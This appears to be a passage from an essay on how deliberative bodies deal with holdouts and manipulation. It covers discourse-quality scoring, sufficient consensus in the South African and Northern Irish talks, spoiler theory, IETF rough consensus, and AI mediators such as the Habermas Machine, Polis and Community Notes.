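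Deliberative democrats have two main replies. Schäfer and Merkel conclude from their review that deliberation has helped disadvantaged people in many settings but can harm them where conditions are bad enough, so they recommend improving the conditions. Hammond goes further and argues that deliberative democracy never depended on organized forums. She reads Habermas as describing a political culture that resists domination, including hidden domination through ideology. Habermas called democratic culture "fundamentally agonal", or built on contest. On Hammond's view, protest is part of deliberative democracy, and criticism of a badly designed forum does not refute it.

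Hammond's reply is persuasive, but in it he concedes most of the activist's case. If the forum is not essential, turning down an invitation to one is weak evidence that someone rejects the exchange of reasons. The Yellow Vests who shunned the Great Debate and argued at roundabouts had not really refused to deliberate. An organizer can identify people who were objecting to unfair terms by offering to change whatever the absentees object to, such as the agenda or the choice of chair, and seeing who then comes.

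### Scoring conduct instead of opinions

California's judges are supposed to look at conduct and ignore opinions. Political scientists have tried to do this with numbers. Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). The Deliberative Reason Index compares pairs of people's opinions, but this one grades what a speaker says. Coders go through a transcript, pick out each speech that contains a demand, and score it on several scales:

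- **Participation:** whether anyone interrupted the speaker.
- **Justification:** from 0 for a bare demand to 3 for at least two complete reasons, each with a clear link to the demand.
- **Content:** whether the speaker appeals to a group's own interest, to no particular interest, or to the common good.
- **Respect:** separate scores for how the speaker treats the groups affected, other people's demands and counterarguments. Ignoring a counterargument scores 0 and valuing it scores 3.
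- **Constructive politics:** whether the speaker holds to a position or offers a compromise.

The index does not score sincerity. Its designers left it out because coders would have to guess at what a speaker really believed.

In a first test on a House of Commons debate, two coders working separately agreed well. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, *κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters a good deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 speeches as respectful and agree on 86 of the 100 overall. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of them, so kappa is only 0.22. Each coder marked ten speeches as disrespectful,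 but they agreed on only three of these. The same problem arises when coders look for a few refusers in a large group.

The index does not measure whether a speaker is right, but it still favors some speakers over others. Someone who describes her damp flat and says "fix it" gets a low score for justification because she does not state the link between the damp and her demand. She also scores low on content if she speaks only for her own family. Young and Sanders wanted groups to take these habits of speech seriously. An experienced lobbyist with a well-prepared speech about the public interest would score much better.

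Human coding is slow, so researchers have turned to language models. Maike Behrendt, Stefan Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained one to detect 20 features of online comments, such as whether they give reasons, and combined these into a single score called AQuA. They weighted each feature by how closely experts' coding of it matched ordinary readers' impressions of which comments were deliberative. This makes the score easy to interpret, but it also means a comment gains points for sounding deliberative to those readers.

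Related research suggests that such systems may treat nonstandard speech unfairly. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on popular collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the human labels, and people who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to label it offensive. In an experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), language models decided whether to convict imaginary defendants based only on a short sample of their speech. The models convicted about 69 per cent of those who spoke African American English and 62 per cent of those who spoke standard American English. Today's models are much more capable and may be fairer, but somebody would have to test each one for this bias before using it to grade citizens.

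Angry speech raises a further problem, because a coder who marks down insults is measuring real disrespect, which doesn't prove a refusal to deliberate. Juror No. 5 in *Thomas* would have scored very badly for respect, and so might Juror No. 1 in *Cleveland*, who interrupted people and talked in generalities. Yet both may have had honest doubts about the evidence, and the courts ruled that the judges should have kept them. The Ruth who had secretly decided to acquit would have scored well, so an organizer who expelled the lowest scorers would keep her and remove people who were angry or clumsy in discussion.

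The short list of behaviours in *Cleveland* is a better guide than a score for overall quality. It is easier to observe whether someone ever answers another person's point, or announces a conclusion before hearing anyone, than to judge whether they argue well, and the result depends less on education or accent. A person or a program could check a transcript for these behaviours and report them to a facilitator, who would ask the member what was wrong. A member who will not explain her views may feel contempt for the discussion, or she may be intimidated by it. Cotey told the judge that she was willing to discuss the case but became intimidated when everyone talked at once and demanded that she justify herself.

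## Procedures for deciding without the holdouts

A group does not need to find out why someone withholds agreement if it can carry on without them. Majority voting is the usual way to do this, but it works badly in talks to end a war or found a state, because the losing side may have an army and has not agreed to accept the result. In the 1990s, negotiators in South Africa and Northern Ireland used a rule called *sufficient consensus*. Under this rule, talks proceed when the parties needed to make an agreement work have agreed, even if others object, but it is hard to decide which parties are needed.

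### South Africa, 1991–94

The Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA) opened in December 1991, less than two years after the white government of F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. About 20 parties took part. They were to seek general consensus and, if they could not reach it, fall back on sufficient consensus.

The court judgment *Government of the Self Governing Territory of KwaZulu versus M J Mahlangu* (Eloff, 1993) quotes the version of the rule that negotiators adopted in March 1993. Sufficient consensus meant that enough parties agreed "to enable the process to move forward". Parties that disagreed could record their objections but were not supposed to hinder the talks. A panel of delegates took turns as chair, and the chair decided whether there was sufficient consensus. Before ruling, the chair had to give objectors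 a chance to talk informally, consult their leaders or refer the question to a technical committee.

The rule set no numerical threshold. Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's chief negotiator, reportedly explained that if the ANC and the government agreed, everyone else could "get stuffed". The other parties could not make a settlement work without the ANC, however many of them agreed. By June 1992, talks had stalled over the majority needed to adopt a new constitution. That month, supporters of Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the government of complicity and suspended its participation, and CODESA came to an end.

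The government and the ANC then negotiated with each other. Full talks resumed in 1993 with 26 participants, including the Conservative Party, which opposed majority rule and had stayed out of CODESA. According to South African History Online, the ANC and the government wanted an elected body to write the final constitution, while Inkatha wanted a conference to settle the form of the state first and expected that conference to choose a federation. Inkatha had few voters outside Zulu-speaking areas, so it stood to lose influence after an election.

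The dispute came to a head over the election date.

1. On 3 June 1993 the negotiating council chose 27 April 1994 by sufficient consensus, but left the matter open until 15 June to win over more parties.
2. On 15 June Inkatha proposed postponing the date until the council had dealt with federalism. Fifteen delegations voted against, eight voted in favour and three abstained. The chair ruled that the motion lacked sufficient consensus, so the date stood.
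3. Inkatha turned down an offer to discuss its motion later and walked out. So did the government of KwaZulu, a territory that apartheid had set aside for Zulus and that Inkatha controlled. The Conservative Party also withdrew.
4. On 25 June members of the Afrikaner Resistance Movement, a white supremacist militia, drove an armoured vehicle through the glass front of the building where the talks were taking place. They occupied the chamber for a few hours, assaulted several people and left.
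5. On 2 July the remaining negotiators confirmed the date.

The KwaZulu government asked the Supreme Court in Pretoria to declare the phrase "sufficient consensus" too vague to guide a chair, and to set aside the chairs' rulings. The court refused in September. It could review the rulings only if the rules were an enforceable contract, and the judge, Eloff, found that the parties were bound in honour only. One of his reasons was that KwaZulu had itself walked out, which suggested that it did not feel legally bound either. He did not decide whether the chairs had followed the rules, which he called "at least debatable".

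The negotiators finished an interim constitution in November. It met part of Inkatha's objection by requiring the elected assembly to respect principles agreed in advance and creating a Constitutional Court to check that it had. Inkatha, the Conservative Party and others had formed the Freedom Alliance. The Independent reported that the alliance wanted separate ballots for the national and regional governments and a promise to consider an Afrikaner state. The ANC and the government said they would consider big changes only after the alliance committed to the election. It refused, because its only leverage was the threat of a boycott and armed resistance.

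Early in 1994 the ANC and the government conceded the second ballot and somewhat stronger provinces anyway. In March the leader of Bophuthatswana, another of apartheid's black territories, lost power after he refused to take part in the election and his civil servants and police rebelled. White militiamen came to rescue him but retreated in disorder, and a policeman shot three of them dead in front of cameras. General Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces and the white right's most capable leader, then entered the election with a new party. Inkatha held out until 19 April, eight days before the main voting day, and officials had to add its name to the printed ballot papers with stickers. In return for joining, it got guarantees for the Zulu monarchy and a promise of international mediation after the election. It won 10.5 per cent of the vote and control of its home province.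 Viljoen's party won 2.2 per cent, and the Conservative Party never took part.

Sufficient consensus worked only because the government and the ANC both backed it. The government controlled the army, the police and the parliament that had to enact the result, and the ANC had the support of most of the population. The talks collapsed when one of them left but continued when Inkatha did, although the rule was much the same. It is harder to say why the holdouts came back, because concessions, a fixed election date and the fall of Bophuthatswana all came within a few months. Political violence killed more than 14,000 people during the transition, between 1990 and 1994, many of them in fighting between supporters of Inkatha and the ANC.

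Inkatha later boycotted the elected assembly too, because the promised mediation never took place. But in 1996 the Constitutional Court refused to approve the assembly's first text, partly because it gave provinces powers "substantially inferior to" those agreed in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution*. So the principles protected some of Inkatha's interests even while it was absent.

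### Northern Ireland, 1975–76 and 1996–98

In May 1974 a strike by Protestant workers brought down Northern Ireland's first government shared between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The British government asked an elected Constitutional Convention to propose a replacement with wide support in both communities. Unionists who opposed sharing power won a majority of the Convention's 78 seats in 1975, so they could pass a report without nationalist votes. That November they did so by 42 to 31, and their report recommended a return to majority rule. The British government rejected it, asked the Convention to try again and dissolved it in March 1976. Britain went on governing Northern Ireland directly, which many unionists preferred to sharing power.

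Twenty years later, the British and Irish governments wrote the requirement for support from both communities into the voting rule. *Rules of Procedure as Adopted Unanimously 29 July 1996* (1996) allowed the chair to propose deciding by sufficient consensus if unanimity proved impossible after reasonable discussion and further attempts at agreement, such as a working group or expert advice. The parties in favour had to be a majority of those taking part, have won a majority of the votes in the election of 30 May 1996, and represent a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. Both governments also had to approve, except on Northern Ireland's internal arrangements.

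Parties had to accept the Mitchell Principles to enter the talks, which were chaired by the former American senator George Mitchell. The principles committed them to exclusively peaceful means, to the disarmament of paramilitary groups, and to accepting any agreement and using only peaceful methods to try to change it. Parties could still support or oppose a united Ireland. The governments at first kept out Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), because the IRA had ended its ceasefire in February 1996. The IRA restored the ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin joined the talks in September.

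Two unionist parties, Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionists (DUP) and the smaller UK Unionists, left for good that summer. Together they had won 22.5 per cent of the vote in 1996, and the rules allowed the other eight parties to continue without them. David Trimble's Ulster Unionists stayed, along with two small loyalist parties linked to Protestant paramilitaries. The others who remained included the SDLP, which was the larger nationalist party, and Alliance, which belonged to neither community. The table applies the four tests to two possible coalitions among the eight.

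| Test | Ulster Unionists, both loyalist parties, SDLP | The same parties with Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes in 1996 | 51% | 58% |
| Share of unionist votes | 57% | 57% |
| Share of nationalist votes | 58% | 58% |
| Number of parties in favour | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Sufficient consensus | No | Yes |

The Ulster Unionists had only 46 per cent of the unionist vote, so they needed at least one of the loyalist parties for a majority. The SDLP could provide a nationalist majority alone, so Sinn Féin had no veto under the rules. The governments wanted Sinn Féin in the talks because an agreement without it was unlikely to end the IRA's campaign.

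The walkout did not make the first three tests easier to pass, because they used votes already cast in 1996. In Egypt, by contrast, the members who remained in the constituent assembly gained control of the text when their opponents left. The unionists who remained in Belfast still had to show that they spoke for a majority of all unionist voters, counting those who had voted for Paisley.

The rules also let the governments remove a party for breaking the Mitchell Principles. In January 1998 a loyalist party left just before the governments could expel it over killings by paramilitaries linked to it. The next month, after the police blamed the IRA for two murders, the governments expelled Sinn Féin for just over two weeks. Both parties later returned. Expulsion was a much milder sanction than the party bans in Germany or Turkey, and a party could end it through its own conduct.

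The negotiators reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998. *The Belfast/Good Friday Agreement* records that 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland and over 94 per cent in the Republic approved the agreement in referendums on 22 May. The referendum let the governments appeal directly to unionist voters while the DUP campaigned for a "no". But unionists were closely divided, and the DUP overtook Trimble's party in 2003 and formed a government with Sinn Féin in 2007, after winning some changes to the agreement.

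The rules of 1996 would have blocked the 1975 Convention's report, but they could not have produced a unionist majority for sharing power. By 1998 the largest unionist party was willing to share power, partly because the default without an agreement had become worse for unionists. Since 1985 the Irish government had held a consultative role in how Britain governed Northern Ireland. The talks also relied on things only governments could provide, such as new laws, early release for prisoners and changes to policing. Without two governments pressing for a settlement, the thresholds would mainly have confirmed that the parties disagreed.

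The agreement itself brought back a veto, because Northern Ireland's government cannot function unless the main unionist and nationalist parties both take part. The DUP kept it from functioning for two years from February 2022 by refusing to take part.

### Which holdouts to accommodate

Stephen Stedman's theory of "spoilers", first published in 1997, covers when to make concessions to holdouts and when to go on without them. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, interests or view of the world, and who use violence to undermine it. By this definition the DUP's walkout was not spoiling. Stedman distinguishes three types of spoiler by their goals and recommends a response to each for the outside powers and organizations that oversee a peace agreement.

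- **Limited spoilers** want something specific, such as security for their followers or a share of power, though they may be willing to die for it. Overseers can offer inducements if the other parties can live with the demands. In Mozambique the United Nations met costly demands from the rebel movement RENAMO, which disarmed and accepted defeat in an election.
- **Greedy spoilers** want more when the costs and risks are low, and less when they are high. Concessions alone encourage further demands. Stedman recommends long-term socialization, which means setting standards of behaviour, rewarding or punishing parties by those standards, and trying to persuade them of their value.
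- **Total spoilers** want all power and will not change their goals. Overseers should defeat them or use the "departing train" strategy, in which the process moves ahead on a fixed timetable and leaves behind anyone who has not joined. The Khmer Rouge boycotted Cambodia's 1993 election, which went ahead without them, and the movement later collapsed.

A wrong diagnosis can be disastrous. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi's movement UNITA lost an election in 1992 and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. Stedman classes UNITA as greedy and says the UN had relied on inducement. In Rwanda, the UN tried to make President Juvénal Habyarimana carry out a peace agreement by threatening to withdraw its peacekeepers. The threat put pressure on him but emboldened Hutu extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. They and their allies went on to commit genocide.

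South Africa's election was set to go ahead on a fixed date with or without the holdouts, but the ANC and the government kept offering them concessions. If they had treated the whole white right as total spoilers, whom no concession would satisfy, they would have missed the chance to bring in Viljoen, who wanted a hearing for Afrikaner self-determination and settled for much less than a state. Nobody could have been sure in 1993, when he was organizing armed men, that he would settle.

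*The Perils of Profiling* (2007), by Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, argues that what spoilers do depends less on their type than on their power and opportunities. On this view, a leader who looks "total" while he has a chance of winning will look "limited" once he has none. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarizes an article arguing that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling. Overseers who call every objector a spoiler may therefore overlook faults in their own plan. A council could make the same mistake with tenants who refuse to discuss a demolition it has already ordered.

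Statistical studies suggest that excluding armed groups from a peace agreement is dangerous, but threatens the agreement itself less than many mediators had assumed. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, examined 82 peace agreements in 40 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2004. In conflicts with several rebel groups, excluding at least one raised the overall risk of renewed violence by 84 per cent. A yearly risk of 10 per cent would thus rise to about 18 per cent. But the groups that had signed were no more likely to return to fighting the government, even when excluded groups kept fighting. In the Philippines, for example, one Muslim separatist movement kept to its 1996 agreement while two others fought on.

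Nilsson attributes this to signatories knowing who is missing and taking the likely violence into account before they sign. This means parties probably sign partial agreements only where they expect them to survive, which limits what the result can show. The 84 per cent figure also lost statistical significance when Nilsson controlled for the number of parties in a different way.

Andrew Reiter's *Fighting over Peace* (2016), a larger study of 300 peace agreements, points in a similar direction (reviewed in Nascimento 2018, *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*). Reiter concluded that spoiling is mostly a bargaining tool for groups whose other methods have failed. He found that it seriously threatens agreements only in specific circumstances and can sometimes strengthen peace in the longer term.

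### Rough consensus among internet engineers

Sufficient consensus depends on who objects, whereas the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to make decisions depend on what the objection is. Anyone can join its working groups, so a company could win a vote by sending more employees. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that a group has *rough consensus* when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. To address an objection without accommodating it, the group must consider it seriously and have a good reason for going ahead anyway.

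Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum gives a rough sense of how strongly the room leans, without a count, and the chair uses it to find out what still needs discussion. Resnick points out that a group with 100 people in favour and five against may not have rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered, while a group with five in favour and 100 against may have it if the 100 only repeat a point the group has already dealt with. If the households with the damp beam used this rule, the woman who had pushed a screwdriver into the wood could delay the decision on her own until someone explained why the beam was safe. The widow who had promised her husband to vote for the boiler could not, because she has no objection to the roof that her neighbours could answer.

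A dispute over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, shows what can happen when a group addresses an objection but does not accommodate it. Older versions let a server set up encryption so that anyone with its one long-lasting key could decrypt recorded traffic. The working group removed this option from version 1.3. In 2016 a banking association objected that banks relied on it to check their internal traffic for fraud and faults. Engineers replied that a thief who stole such a key could read years of private messages, and that banks could keep using the older version inside their own networks. The banks' supporters later proposed an optional way to allow inspection. After a long argument in London in March 2018, a hum showed no consensus for taking up the proposal, and version 1.3 came out that August without it. Another standards body, ETSI, soon published a variant that gave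 the banks much of what they wanted.

The chair has a good deal of power under this procedure, because the chair judges whether the group has really answered an objection, though dissenters can appeal. But the IETF cannot force anyone to use its standards, which succeed only if companies and programmers adopt them. The procedure can work without coercion because people who lose can use something else, as the banks did. South Africans who disliked the interim constitution had no such alternative, and neither do nine households that share a roof.

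The procedure also works best when objections are about facts. An engineer can show that a protocol fails under heavy load, and others can repeat the test. No test would have settled whether South Africa should be a federation. Even in engineering groups, according to Resnick, some factions keep raising the same issues, and some people leave because they think the group has made terrible compromises to please everyone.

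### Other ways to break a deadlock

Zulueta-Fülscher describes several devices that can keep constitutional talks going before anyone has to decide without the holdouts. One is the single text, in which the parties work on one document that marks what they still dispute instead of defending rival drafts. This gives power to whoever writes the document. In Belfast, Mitchell presented a single draft four days before the agreement, with a section on cross-border cooperation that the two governments had written. The Ulster Unionists rejected that section, and the talks continued because the Irish government agreed to renegotiate it. A single text can work without force, but only if its drafters are willing to change it.

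Another procedure is to defer the decision. After three years of argument about a national language, India's constitution made Hindi the official language but allowed English for official purposes for 15 years, after which parliament could extend its use. A 1963 law allowed English to continue past the deadline, but protests and riots still broke out in the Tamil-speaking south as the deadline approached in January 1965. A 1967 amendment then made it very hard to drop English without the consent of the states that did not use Hindi. Deferral let India adopt a constitution before settling the language question, but it worked only because a functioning parliament could take up the question later.

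Interim texts carry the same risk on a larger scale. Burundi went through several interim constitutions, and the last, adopted in 2004, became permanent the following year. Somalia adopted a provisional constitution in 2012 and left parts of it unfinished. Parliament was still revising it in 2024, when the regional government of Puntland rejected the changes and stopped recognizing the federal government. An interim text needs parties strong enough to govern under it and willing to finish it, as the ANC and the National Party were in South Africa.

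A scheduled review gives losers a date when they can try again. Brazil's 1988 constitution provided for a referendum five years later on whether to keep a presidential system, and voters kept it. Losers have less reason to wait if they expect to lose the second time too. Nepal's parliament could amend the 2015 constitution immediately, and it soon increased representation for the southern groups that had protested. The groups called this insufficient, and in 2017 parliament rejected a bill that could have led to new provincial boundaries.

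The parties can also refer a dispute to outsiders. In 2013, talks on Tunisia's constitution stalled after gunmen murdered two opposition politicians. Organizations representing workers, employers, lawyers and human rights activists persuaded the parties to return. These mediators had no formal authority, but the trade union federation could call a general strike. The Islamist governing party had also just watched Egypt's army overthrow the Muslim Brotherhood. Respected mediators without that leverage might have found it much harder to get the parties to listen.

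Under South Africa's interim constitution, if the elected assembly could not adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority, a panel of experts would suggest amendments. If that failed, the text could go to a referendum. Zulueta-Fülscher reports that the prospect of a referendum may have done more than the experts to make the parties compromise. She also warns that some parties may allow or encourage a deadlock if the procedure for breaking it would give them more power. Approval by referendum would have required 60 per cent of the vote, and the ANC had won almost 63 per cent in 1994, so its opponents had more to fear from a deadlock than it did.

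## How AI mediators handle refusal and manipulation

An *AI mediator* collects participants' views, then drafts, selects or revises statements for the group. It does for ordinary citizens some of what George Mitchell did with his single draft in Belfast. A human mediator can also take a delegate aside and ask what he would really settle for. Most AI mediators receive only what participants type and how they vote, so insincerity is a bigger problem for them than shouting or delay.

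### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants in groups of up to five answered questions on topics such as immigration, climate change and childcare, without ever meeting or talking to one another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which took about 15 minutes per question.

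1. Each participant writes a short opinion and gives reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
3. A second model, the reward model, estimates how much each participant would agree with each draft, going by what that participant wrote. The system turns the estimates into a predicted ranking for every participant.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts. This is a simulated election, because no participant has voted yet.
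5. Participants see the leading drafts and rank them. The one with the best combined ranking becomes the group's first statement.
6. Everyone writes a critique of this statement. The first model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first statement, and the system repeats steps 3 to 5.
7. Participants choose between the first statement and the revised one.

The simulated election did more than the drafting to produce statements that people liked. The election depends on the reward model, which was trained on real participants' rankings. Although the reward model was small and old-fashioned even in 2024, it predicted people's preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model. Today's models may have closed the gap.

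In an earlier system, the designers experimented with adding up predicted scores instead of combining rankings. One variant counted only the least satisfied participant, so someone who disliked every statement but one could have dictated the result. Rankings limit the effect of exaggerated dislike because a participant can do no more than rank a statement last.

In one session on compulsory voting, the system proposed raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the five participants had mentioned. Four ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth sent no critique and still disagreed at the end. Nobody can tell from this whether the fifth participant had rejected the process, had considered the statement and found it wrong, or had stepped away.

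The format prevents several kinds of refusal. Because participants never meet, they can't shout each other down, use a roll call to intimidate each other, or keep talking until the meeting has to end. A participant who sends nothing does not hold up the others.

### What the 2024 study found

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Participants also found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, and about equally good at including the minority's. The human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the study does not show how the system compares with professional mediators.

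Disagreement fell in groups that had AI mediation but not in groups without a mediator, which suggests that reading and criticizing a joint statement had some effect of its own. Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the study as a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population.

The researchers measured whose views the statements reflected by converting opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning and calculating how close they were. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the size of each side. The statements revised after the critiques gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, probably because people who dislike a statement have more to write about it than people who are content with it.

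Giving dissenters extra weight can be useful, because a minority that loses every vote might still influence the wording, but it also rewards people for complaining. If one of five participants objects to every draft and the other four reply "fine by me", the system has only the objector's comments to work from when it revises. The dissenter in the model by Wang and colleagues gained in a similar way. In the last step, the other four can protect themselves somewhat by rejecting the revision and keeping the first statement. But they have to notice what they have conceded, and participants generally preferred the revised statements.

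In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences". They also ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. The 2024 study did not test this, because no law or budget depended on the statements and participants had little reason to lie.

### How a false ranking can win

Suppose that seven of the owners with the leaking roof are choosing among three statements. Statement A is to repair the roof and start saving for a boiler, B is to repair the roof and save nothing, and C is to buy the boiler. Their honest rankings, from best to worst, are:

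- two owners: B, A, C
- one owner: B, C, A
- two owners: C, A, B
- two owners: A, B, C

The Schulze rule starts by comparing the statements in pairs. A, the compromise, beats each of the others by four votes to three, so it wins. Now suppose the two owners who prefer B, then A, then C pretend to like C, the boiler, better than the compromise, and report B, C, A instead.

| Pair | Honest rankings | After two owners misreport |
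|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 4–3 | A wins 4–3 |
| A against C | A wins 4–3 | C wins 5–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–2 | B wins 5–2 |

Each statement now loses to one of the others. The Schulze rule breaks such a circle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as its weakest victory. A beats B directly with four votes, but B beats C and C beats A with five votes each, so B has a chain to A with a strength of five and finishes ahead of A. B also finishes ahead of C, because it beats C directly with five votes, while C's chain back to B, through A, has a strength of only four. B therefore wins, and the two owners get their first choice by lying about how they rank the other two statements.

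The trick is risky. If only one of the two lies, A and B tie. If the two owners who want the boiler notice, they can put A first so that it wins again. And if the two supporters of A retaliate by putting B last, C wins, even though all four owners who lied like it least.

Changing the voting rule would not eliminate manipulation. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule for choosing among three or more options will sometimes reward voters for submitting a false ranking, unless it relies on chance or lets one person decide. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule partly because it is fairly hard to manipulate.

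A participant in the Habermas Machine can misreport her ranking of the drafts, or she can write an opinion meant to change the ranking that the reward model predicts for her. The second method is harder to control because she hasn't seen the drafts and can only guess what the model will predict. Tessler and colleagues think some people might learn to do it with repeated use, and they call for tests in which researchers deliberately try to manipulate the system. They also suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would help honest people whose rankings are predicted wrongly, including those who do not write standard English, but it would also show a dishonest participant how closely the prediction matched the ranking she wanted.

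Larger groups create another opportunity for manipulation. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. If the result at every stage followed the majority, a bloc of only 216 people would control the outcome if it held six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Organizers can make this very unlikely by assigning people to tables randomly.

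### Bridging in Polis and Community Notes

When a platform ranks statements by total support, a large enough bloc can promote whatever it likes. *Bridging* prevents this by ranking statements by support from people who usually disagree. Polis, an online platform for large public consultations, uses a simple version. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software sorts people into groups that have voted alike. To find statements with support across groups, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes:

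*score* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Here *p*₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with the statement, and *k* is the number of groups. Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. If 90 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one support a statement, it has 74 per cent support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement with 65 per cent support in both groups scores 0.42, so it ranks higher.

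Community Notes, a system on the social network X, applies the same principle to fact-checking. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Facebook and TikTok have since adopted versions of it. Meta's *Community Notes* states that a note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula behind X's version. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

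*r̂ᵤₙ* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

where *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *iᵤ* is the user's leniency and *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness. The last two terms, *fᵤ* and *fₙ*, place the user and the note on a political scale on which zero is the middle. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on political position, so the algorithm attributes a rating to politics whenever it can. It publishes a note only if *iₙ* is above 0.4 and *fₙ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

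Suppose *μ* is 0.17, users have average leniency (*iᵤ* = 0), and half of them are at 0.5 on the political scale and half at −0.5. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0.6 gets a predicted rating of 0.67 from users at 0.5 and 0.07 from users at −0.5. A note with a helpfulness of 0.45 and a position of 0.1 gets 0.67 and 0.57. If nine in ten raters were at 0.5, the notes would have similar average ratings, 0.61 and 0.66, but the algorithm would publish only the second.

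A hostile bloc therefore cannot promote a note by itself unless some of its members have passed themselves off as opponents. The algorithm treats support from the bloc alone as a sign that the note is partisan.

### Whether a hostile bloc can sink a statement

In Polis, a bloc can block a statement more easily than it can promote one. A bloc that votes alike may form a group of its own, and its votes then count as much in the product as those of a much larger group. If only 5 per cent of the bloc agree with the statement that scored 0.42, its score falls to 0.02. This works only if the bloc is selective, because voting against everything multiplies every score by about the same number and leaves the order unchanged. A refuser who rejects the whole exercise would thus do less damage than a partisan who votes only against particular statements.

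Indiscriminate opposition also works in Community Notes, because a note appears only if it reaches a fixed threshold. This default favours anyone who wants no notes at all. Even without sabotage, few notes succeed. According to figures cited by Truong and colleagues, X published 8.3 per cent of the notes that volunteers wrote between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

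Outsiders can't know which real raters are acting in bad faith, so Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ones. They created 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with about as many ratings per note as in the real data. They set how helpful each note was in advance, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even with no hostile raters, the algorithm left around 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished. The cause seems to be a shortage of ratings, because the figure was about 1 per cent in a smaller test where everyone rated every note.

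They then added raters who marked down every note they thought deserved publication. When these made up about 12 per cent of the raters, the algorithm stopped publishing any helpful notes. In other simulations, the hostile raters attacked only notes from one political side. About 20 per cent of raters could then suppress all of that side's helpful notes, while the other side's notes appeared as usual. Where honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent could suppress nine in ten.

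Community Notes tries to filter out saboteurs by discarding the ratings of anyone who matches the algorithm's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. The filter caught most saboteurs while they were few. Above about 12 per cent, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings no longer looked unusual. Trimmed averages fail just as abruptly when a group has even one more stubborn member than the method can tolerate.

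These percentages come from simulations in which saboteurs always knew which notes were good and were spread at random across them. Real saboteurs would make mistakes, but they could also concentrate on a few notes. The real data contain about 133 million ratings of 1.9 million notes, or about 71 per note. If saboteurs added 18 hostile ratings to an average note, those would make up about a fifth of its total, although nobody has shown that a fifth is also enough when saboteurs target particular notes.

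Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from every side and watching for sudden drops in the number of notes that one side gets published. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Platforms could also give more weight to raters whose past ratings have been consistent and informative, even if they often disagree with the majority. This would protect honest dissenters better than the present filter, but a saboteur could behave well for months to gain influence and then misuse it.

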